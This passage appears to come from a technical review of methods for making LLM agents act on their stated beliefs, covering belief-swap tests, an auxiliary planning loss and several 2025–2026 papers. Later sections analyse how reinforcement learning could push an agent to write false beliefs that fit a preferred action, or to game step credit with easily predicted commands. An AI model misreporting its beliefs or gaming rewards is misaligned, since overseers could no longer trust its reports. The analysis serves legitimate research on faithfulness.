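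In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained small models to reverse their original answers, training only the stated views in some runs and only the actions in others. The trained answers changed far more often than the untrained ones, and many of the untrained answers that did change ended up contradicting the trained ones. For example, a model might say that children must finish school but act as if they needn't. Once training has reversed the statement, the action already fits and should stay the same, but in such cases the action often changed too.

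Xu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind statements and the knowledge behind actions are not in "a unified space". For models without earlier instruction training, there is a simpler explanation. They had only weak preferences between the options, so almost any further training could have changed an answer.

Training on matched statements and actions worked better. The table shows how often the two agreed after training, where chance is 50%.

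| Extra training data | Mistral-7B-Instruct | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same questions repeated | 71% | 62% | 53% |
| Paraphrases of the questions | 74% | 64% | 55% |
| Newly generated matching data | 86% | 69% | 63% |

After such training, a model's reports and actions would agree just as well if they came from two separate habits, so the higher scores don't show that the models act on their stated views.

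Work on implanted facts is more encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treat a false fact as true. The fact often affected the models' answers to related questions, including rough estimates several logical steps away, though facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle. Training on statements can therefore change a model's other answers too. The results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues partly because the synthetic documents present a fact in many contexts, whereas Xu and colleagues trained on short multiple-choice answers. But belief reports need a different kind of training, because the model writes them anew on each turn, whereas an implanted fact is stored in its weights.

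### A penalty for ignoring the belief

In a deterministic teacher's transcripts, each history appears only with its matching belief, so the SFT loss can't distinguish a student that reads the belief from one that ignores it. If the teacher has a planner, a developer can generate the missing cases:

1. Take a history *h* from the transcripts.
2. Sample a substitute belief *b′*, such as one that the teacher wrote after a different history.
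3. Have the planner compute *a\**(*b′*), the best action under that belief.
4. Put *b′* in the belief field and penalise the student if it gives this action a low probability.

The full loss is then

loss = SFT loss + μ · E[−log p(*a\**(*b′*) | *h*, *b′*)]

where E is the average over histories and substitute beliefs, and μ sets the weight of the new term. This auxiliary planning loss applies only to the action. If it also covered the tokens of *b′*, the student would learn to write beliefs that don't fit the evidence.

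In the umbrella example, both students give a probability of 0.99 to the action their rule picks, but the history-reader's rule uses the clouds and the belief-reader's rule uses the written number. On a cloudy morning, let *b′* be 0.6 or 0.1 with equal chance. The planner packs the umbrella when *b′* is 0.6 and leaves it behind when *b′* is 0.1.

| Student | SFT action loss (bits) | New term if *b′* = 0.6 | New term if *b′* = 0.1 | Average of new term |
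|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-reader | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 3.33 |
| Belief-reader | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When *b′* is 0.1, the history-reader gives the planner's action a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. It could reduce this loss by giving less extreme probabilities. With μ = 1, the best it can do without reading the belief is to pack with probability 0.75, which still gives a total action loss of 1.62 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for the belief-reader.

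How strongly the loss favours the belief-reader depends on the sampled beliefs. A student that ignores the belief can't get the new term below the entropy of the planner's action, which measures how much that action varies with *b′* and is 1 bit here. If only 2% of the substitute beliefs changed the planner's action, the entropy would be 0.14 bits, and the new term would do little to change the student. In the campsite game, substitute beliefs would provide a useful signal about how to divide the middle-ranked item, but almost none about whether to accept an offer.

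The auxiliary loss uses the planner's answers to the kind of "do" question that de Haan and colleagues proposed asking an expert. The planner is a program, so it can produce an answer for any belief with very little compute. The approach therefore needs the list of actions and utilities that a run-time planner would need, but only during training.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact loss on an agent that writes a belief before it acts. The counterfactual objective in *SCOTT* is closely related, but it applies to rationales for answers to questions. A fair test would include a control student that gets the same number of extra planner examples with unswapped beliefs. Otherwise, an improvement could come from seeing more of the planner's decisions. The main measure should be the correct-change rate on beliefs and histories the student has not seen, rather than the task score,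 which might fall because the student would also act on its mistaken beliefs.

### Coding agents that forecast their results

The tested methods closest to this one train the belief or reward the outcome. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to state a belief before every action. The model reasons, then sums up the situation in a sentence. It forecasts whether the check it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It then marks the forecast "trust" or "abstain" and issues the command. Software compares the forecast with the result, so no other model has to judge the belief.

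In the first stage of training, Ge and colleagues added forecasts to successful runs after the fact and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving the task, trains its forecasts on actual results, and gives each step extra credit according to whether the model was right to trust its forecasts. The table shows the percentage of real software issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

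| Training | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without beliefs | 23.4 | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| SFT with beliefs | 24.8 | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without beliefs | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a written memory of past steps | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with beliefs, no step credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| Full method | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

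Under SFT, adding beliefs raised the scores by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. This small gain could mean that the model learned to imitate the forecasts but not to use them, or that the forecasts were too inaccurate to be worth using. The 32B model's forecasts were right only 44% of the time when reinforcement learning began and 69% of the time when it ended.

The version without step credit, which comes closest to isolating the belief, beat reinforcement learning without beliefs by 1.0, 1.8 and 3.2 points. At the two smaller sizes, most of that gain could come from keeping written notes of any kind, since the version with a memory of past steps scored only 0.2 points lower. Learning to forecast might also improve the model's general understanding of code, which could help it choose commands without relying on its forecasts. Ge and colleagues report no belief swap that would separate these explanations.

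The forecast certainly affects the action in one optional part of the system. When the model abstains or predicts a failure, software samples three more commands, each with its own forecast, and runs the one with the most favourable forecast. This added 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points at the three sizes. Swapping the forecasts would change which command runs, but the software makes that choice, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned to use its forecasts.

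A good result doesn't require a good forecast either. On one issue in Django, a web framework, the winning candidate ran a script meant to reproduce a bug, with a forecast that the script's checks would pass. The checks failed, which confirmed the bug, and the agent went on to fix it.

The label "trust" is also weaker than it sounds. In Ge and colleagues' worked example, a correct trusted forecast earns 0.05, a wrong one costs 0.0625, and abstaining costs 0.02. If *q* is the probability that the forecast is right, trusting it pays better than abstaining when

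0.05*q* − 0.0625(1 − *q*) > −0.02

which holds for any *q* above 0.38. A model that maximised this reward would therefore trust some forecasts that it expected to be wrong.

### Training beliefs about hidden facts

ANTE's beliefs are about the result of the agent's next command. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) trained beliefs about hidden facts and about a partner. In one of their tasks, two agents build a bridge in the game Minecraft. Some pillars in the gap are safe supports and others are traps, and each agent sees only a small area. A small network condenses what an agent has seen and heard into a vector, which the agent's language model receives together with its history.

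Auxiliary losses train this network to predict hidden facts, such as which pillars are safe, and the kind of action the partner will take. Averaged over six tasks, the full method scored 13.3 points higher than similar reinforcement learning without the belief vector. Training on hidden facts alone raised the score by 8.4 points, and training on the partner's actions alone raised it by 5.4.

The test sets are small, with three maps for the bridge task. The largest gain, from 59.2% to 77.5%, comes from 15 tasks on a simulated phone. Chen and colleagues didn't test the vector without either auxiliary loss, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model a tidier version of its observations. The losses reward accurate predictions but don't require the language model to use them. Because the vector is a separate input, an experimenter could easily replace it with one from another situation,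 but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied a fault they call belief inertia, in which an agent keeps its expectation after seeing evidence against it. For example, a household agent may see a knife on the counter and then reason that it still has to find one. Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases from fine-tuned agents and measured how strongly the models favoured "yes" or "no" when asked about the overlooked fact. Before the action that produced this evidence, the models leaned neither way. After the action, but before its result arrived, they had formed a strong and wrong belief. The result weakened this belief but did not reverse it.

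When Wang and colleagues added a true description of the situation to the history, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The agents could evidently use the information in this form. But all of these cases started with a wrong belief, so the experiment tested only changes from wrong to correct beliefs. Adding a false description would show whether the agents also follow a belief that the evidence contradicts.

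Their remedy makes the agent write what it expected to happen, compare this with what it observed, and update a written belief. On the next turn, that belief replaces most of the history, so the design is partly an information bottleneck. The table shows success on unfamiliar tasks for Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) |
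|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| SFT with the belief steps | 56.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 70.8% | 52.8% |
| GRPO with the belief steps | 79.1% | 70.8% |

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ways of writing a belief and found that theirs did best. In a separate test with prompting alone, it scored 49.8% against 46.3% for repeated reflection, while using fewer reasoning tokens. This suggests that the content of the extra text matters, not just its length, but perhaps not in the way intended. The model writes its expectation after seeing the new observation, so it can adjust the expectation to fit. It can also still read that observation when it chooses an action, so higher success doesn't establish that the action depends on the updated belief.

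### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to act on accurate beliefs without a separate loss for beliefs, if doing so brings more reward. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, using a game with several buttons that give different average rewards. The player has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many of its 50 turns on bad ones.

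A standard strategy called UCB scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus for having been pressed rarely. A button that has never been pressed has an infinite score. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to compute these scores and then act on them. In about 90% of its turns, the model correctly worked out which button to press. It pressed that button on only 24% of those turns, and on 64% it instead pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

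In the paper's example, the model gives the untried buttons infinite scores and writes that it will explore them later. It then declares that green has the highest score, at 1.47, and presses it. The action follows the stated decision, but the decision contradicts the scores, much as in Claude Haiku's poker hands. The scores are instructions about what to try, not probabilities, so this is a related problem rather than a direct test of beliefs.

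Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions on their own reasoning. Training generally reduced the reward lost by pressing inferior buttons, though the 9B model did better without it in one comparison. The trained 2B model also explored more, trying 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing a new one raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. They say that the training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap only in the 27B model before any such training and report no repeat of the test on a trained model.

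The ablations do show that written reasoning matters during reinforcement learning. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. With SFT, however, a student trained on the UCB strategy's actions alone came close to the strategy's own performance, as did one trained on the actions with the calculations written out. The second student may have used the calculations it wrote, but it didn't need them to perform that well.

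In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues changed which parts of an episode the model learns from. Once an agent loses track of the problem, its later turns are mostly uninformative, and reinforcement learning may penalize or reward the wrong steps. Their method, T³, ends the episode when it detects this. It improved performance by up to 30 points on five tasks and reduced token use by up to 34%. As Ge and colleagues point out, T³ leaves the belief implicit, so there is no belief report to swap. An agent that keeps track of the problem should make better decisions whether or not it writes down what it believes.

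### Obeying the belief only in its trained format

Suppose a developer trains the umbrella agent with the auxiliary planning loss, repeats the belief swap and finds that the agent now changes its action whenever it should. The agent may have learned to weigh the probability of rain against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, or it may have learned to pack one whenever the number between two particular tags is above 0.5.

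An experimenter can separate these by changing the format. The substitute belief could be written as a sentence, such as "it will probably stay dry", or moved elsewhere in the prompt. An agent that uses the belief should still respond to it. This is worth checking because Aggarwal's small model, fine-tuned on 540 cases, generalized better to new subjects than to new response formats. Adding a few paraphrases to the training data may not prevent the problem, since paraphrases raised agreement by only two or three points in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

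Changing the utilities is a stricter test. If a dry day without an umbrella is worth 20 instead of 10, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 20(1 − *p*), and the switching point moves from 0.5 to 0.75. At a written probability of 0.6, the planner now leaves the umbrella, but an agent that has only learned which numbers go with which action will still pack it.

### Writing a belief to fit the action

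An agent may also choose its action first and then write a belief that justifies it. For example, an agent that dislikes carrying things might decide to leave the umbrella and then write 0.3 as the probability of rain. If an experimenter changes the 0.3 to 0.6, the agent packs the umbrella, so it passes the belief swap even though its decision determined its original report. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models' decisions, the models' reasoning often justified the steered decision, which suggests that this can happen.

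Reinforcement learning could encourage an agent to write false beliefs. Suppose training has made the agent pack an umbrella only when it writes a probability of rain above 0.5, but its owner hates getting wet and would want the umbrella at any probability above 0.3. If the real probability is 0.4, the agent earns more reward by writing 0.6. It then packs the umbrella, which is the right decision and follows from its written belief, but that belief is false. Ordinary SFT creates less pressure to misreport because it also trains the student to reproduce the teacher's belief.

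An experimenter can expose this by keeping the evidence the same and changing only the utilities. An umbrella's weight doesn't affect the weather, so making the umbrella heavier shouldn't change the agent's written probability of rain. If the probability falls, the agent is adjusting its belief to the action it prefers. Making the agent choose before it writes its belief, as in the test for early decisions, would show whether it had already settled on the action.

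ANTE's forecasts need a different test, because the model can't predict a command's result until it has chosen the command. The experimenter could change a forecast from "pass" to "fail" just before the model issues the command and see whether it switches to a different one. The experimenter should also check whether training has made the commands less useful. The step credit trains the choice of command as well as the decision to trust the forecast, so a model could get some of that credit by running commands whose results are easy to predict.
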